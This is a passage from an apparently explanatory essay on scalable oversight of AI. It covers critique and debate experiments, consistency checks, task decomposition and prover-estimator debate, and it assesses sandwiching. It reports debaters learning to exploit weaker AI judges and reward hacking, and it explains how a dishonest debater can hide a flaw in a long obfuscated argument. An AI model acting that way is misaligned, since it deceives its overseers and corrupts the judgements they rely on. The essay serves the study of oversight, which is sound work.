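5. The two models can debate the critique for up to five turns each. The models not involved then vote on it, and if they disagree, a person decides.

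The judge only has to decide, for example, whether a counterexample refutes one step of a proof. The rule about gaps also helps, because it lets judges reject an obscure answer for a stated reason rather than just because they feel lost.

Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models in 44 areas of mathematics. The models wrote 352 questions and attempted 2,464 answers, and the human judges, who all had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science, spent about 90 hours on the disputed claims. The researchers then estimated the probability that an answer survives as

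1 / (1 + e^−(β − α − δ))

where β is the answering model's strength, α is the question-writer's strength, and δ allows some of its questions to be harder than others. The ranking by β agreed well with the models' results on three human-written mathematics competitions, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85.

The ranking hardly changed when GPT-3.5, by far the weakest of the eight models at answering, replaced the human judges. This is encouraging for people who have to judge models better than themselves. But the models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, so even a judge who made quite a few mistakes could have put them in nearly the right order. It is harder to judge whether to rely on one particular answer.

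The method also works only where a wrong answer contains an error someone can point to. Wentworth's fusion generator contains no such error, because it does exactly what the user asked for. A critic looking for mistakes in the design would report nothing about bombs unless someone told it to look for dangers too.

### Contradictions

Marro and colleagues took answers that no critic had broken and compared pairs that addressed the same question. In 4.2% of pairs, the answers contradicted each other, so at least one was wrong. The rate was 14–18% for pairs involving GPT-3.5 but at most 0.4% for pairs of leading models. They suggest that the method misses fewer errors as models improve, which may be right, but leading models will also agree when they make the same mistake.

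Checking an AI's answers for contradictions is useful because judges don't need to know the right answers. If an AI forecasts a 70% chance that a bill will pass and a 45% chance that it won't, the two forecasts are wrong by at least 15 points in total, although nobody yet knows which is worse. Using such checks in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found that a chess engine far stronger than any human sometimes gave very different values to equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get worse and then better again, and an AI acting as a judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a crime to the defendant's record.

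Consistency is a weak standard, though. Forecasts of 60% and 40% pass the check even if the real chances are 10% and 90%. An AI trained to pass consistency checks might become more accurate, or it might only learn to repeat its mistakes consistently.

### Smaller questions

People can also judge an answer in parts. OpenAI tried this with whole books in 2021. A model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the book. People could judge each summary against the short text it came from, so they didn't have to read the book. Only about 5% of the final summaries were as good as human-written ones. A likely difficulty is that a detail in an early chapter may become important only because of the ending, and someone who sees only the early passage can't know to keep it.

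Mathematics is easier to split into steps that people can judge separately. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 ratings of individual steps in solutions to competition problems. A reward model trained on such ratings picked a correct solution from many attempts for 78% of the test problems, compared with 72% for one trained only on whether final answers were right. A rater can often check one line of algebra without knowing what comes next. A single clause of a contract is much harder to judge by itself, because another clause may cancel it.

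### Debate

Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, breaks a question down only where two AIs disagree. Two copies of a model defend opposing answers and attack each other's arguments. A human judge picks the winner, which receives the reward in training. The judge doesn't have to assess everything either side has said, because each debater has a reason to steer the debate towards the other's weakest point. The proposal relies on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than lying convincingly.

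In theory, debate makes a judge much more powerful. With perfect debaters, a judge limited to polynomial time can correctly answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. With only one adviser, the same judge is limited to NP. One participant in the discussion of checking and finding guessed that recognising the first half of a plan to take over the world is closer to a PSPACE problem. However, real debaters aren't perfect, and judges make mistakes that these theoretical results leave out.

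Early experiments gave mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer questions about a long text. The next year, Michael and colleagues let debaters read a story that the judges couldn't see. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. In 2024, Khan and colleagues reported that human judges were right 88% of the time with AI debaters and 60% with no help. Both later studies marked which quotations really came from the story, and this small outcome test let judges spot invented ones.

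Much of debate's benefit may come from hiding the story from the judge. When Kenton and colleagues gave AI judges the same information as the debaters in 2024, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. A commenter on Cotra's original post had suggested that an easy way to create non-experts is to hide facts from people or give them too little time. But the commenter thought this left out the harder case, where people lack the right concepts and might not understand the task even after years of study.

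### Debates before human judges

Two more recent trials tested whether debate can correct people's existing beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate after debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

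The larger trial, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), had 507 human participants. It used pairs of true and false claims about ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant chose the claim they believed, rated their confidence, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The debaters had no hidden text, so their advantage came only from knowing more.

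Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, a statistically significant gain, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may be a return towards chance. Its final accuracy was 9 points above the consultancy group's, but the groups seem to have had only about 90 and 80 people, so that gap could easily be luck. The trial is evidence that debate helps, but 58% accuracy is still poor.

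Carro and colleagues also looked for better ways to use the judges. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate together afterwards added nothing. Across the single-judge and group-discussion conditions, 61% of all judgements were correct, compared with 75% of the most confident quarter or so. A developer could act on those confident judgements and send the rest to someone better informed, but this works only if confidence still predicts accuracy after debaters have learned to make judges feel confident.

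Replacing people with weaker AI judges didn't work reliably. When the AI judges were given no prior beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. In another test, copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed their verdicts in groups, with some instructed to hold true beliefs and others false ones. Outnumbered members who were right gave up their answer more often than outnumbered members who were wrong. In groups of different models, this pattern reversed.

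Judges have another difficulty when they know that the AI is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) presents two studies of people in this position and concludes that giving them useful help isn't easy. One reason is arithmetic. As the AI gets more accurate, it makes fewer mistakes for a judge to correct, so it takes fewer wrongly overturned answers to outweigh the corrections. Suppose an AI answers 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A judge who corrects five of its ten mistakes but overturns six of its correct answers ends up with 89 right, one fewer than if they had accepted everything.

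In all these trials, the debaters had no chance to learn from the judges' verdicts, as they would in training. Evidence about debate training is only starting to appear. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model writes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies and a judge decides. RLAIF is RLHF with an AI in place of the human raters. The researchers found that this training led to less exploitation of the judge's mistakes than ordinary RLAIF. But Carro and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment in which debate training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics while the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work comparing four kinds of oversight game. For a given gap in ability, debate did best, but all four became less successful as the supervised AI grew stronger.

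### Arguments too long to search

Even a judge who makes no mistakes can fail to identify the truth if neither debater can find the flaw in an argument. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. A dishonest debater presents a long argument for a false conclusion, so some step must be wrong, but neither debater knows which.

Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. The debater splits the range of possible factors in half and makes a separate claim for each half that it contains no factor. The opponent has run a standard test that can show a number isn't prime without revealing its factors, so it knows that one claim is false, but it has to guess which. If it guesses correctly, the first debater splits that half again and makes the same two claims. The opponent would need about 1,000 correct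 guesses in a row to find a factor. Here the judge could run the test too, but in a dispute about whether an AI is safe, there may be no such test.

No simple rule solves this. If an argument wins whenever nobody can find a flaw in it, dishonest debaters will hide flaws in long arguments, but if the judge rejects every long argument, correct ones will lose too. Recchia and colleagues describe a related problem with answers that depend on intuition. A model may be right about which word is most likely to come next in a document but unable to explain all the patterns behind its guess. Debate would then reward it for choosing a word that is easier to defend.

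The most developed response is prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, doesn't have to say which of them is false. It gives each one a probability, and the prover then has to pick a probability it thinks is wrong and defend that choice. If an argument needs all of 1,000 independent steps and the estimator gives each a 99.5% chance of being true, the whole argument has a chance of

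0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

A prover who doesn't know where the flaw is will struggle to show that any particular estimate is too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses, provided the argument is stable, which roughly means that its conclusion doesn't depend on tiny differences in the estimates.

That condition is demanding. If each step has a 99.99% chance of being true, the same argument is about 90% likely to be sound, so the verdict depends on differences of half a percentage point that no judge could notice. The method may therefore still reject some long arguments that are correct. It is also still mostly theoretical, and the human trials of debate used much simpler formats.

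### Were the experts kept out?

Wentworth wanted experts to grade the result of sandwiching but take no part in the training. Several of the studies meet this condition only because they didn't train anything. In 2022, for example, Bowman and colleagues had people consult an AI model about difficult exam questions and a story they didn't have time to read in full. With the model's help, people did better than either they or the model did alone, and the researchers used the correct answers only for grading. But they measured people's judgement and didn't train a model on it. The same is true of Carro and colleagues' trial.

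Khan and colleagues came closer to meeting the condition. They made their debaters more persuasive without using the correct answers, and this made the judges more accurate. McAleese and colleagues didn't meet it, because they trained their critic partly on bugs that programmers had inserted in the code, so the trainers knew what the critic should find. This didn't require a superior expert, since inserting a bug is easier than finding one. In a 2024 study, Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model could check, which made its solutions to school mathematics problems easier for people to follow. But the weaker model had learned from known correct answers.

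Even where the experimenters used no expert data, the models had usually been through a lot of training already. Companies don't publish all the data they use to make a model truthful and helpful, so outsiders can't confirm that the data contains no expert judgements. Claude Opus 4.5 may debate honestly partly because specialists helped train it.

None of this work directly tests Wentworth's prediction, made with 80% confidence, that sandwiching has no general solution without major conceptual progress. The results so far fit his prediction slightly better than they fit the opposite view, because the benefits of debate and critics depend so much on the task. This evidence is weak because researchers have done little sandwiching in the full sense, and nearly two years after Cotra's post, one reader could point to hardly any. Prover–estimator debate might be part of the conceptual progress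 Wentworth had in mind, in which case its success wouldn't prove him wrong.

A direct test would have non-experts use the same method to train models in several subjects, such as medicine, contract law and programming. Specialists who had no part in the training would then compare those models with ones that specialists had trained. The published experiments with human judges haven't done this even for one subject.
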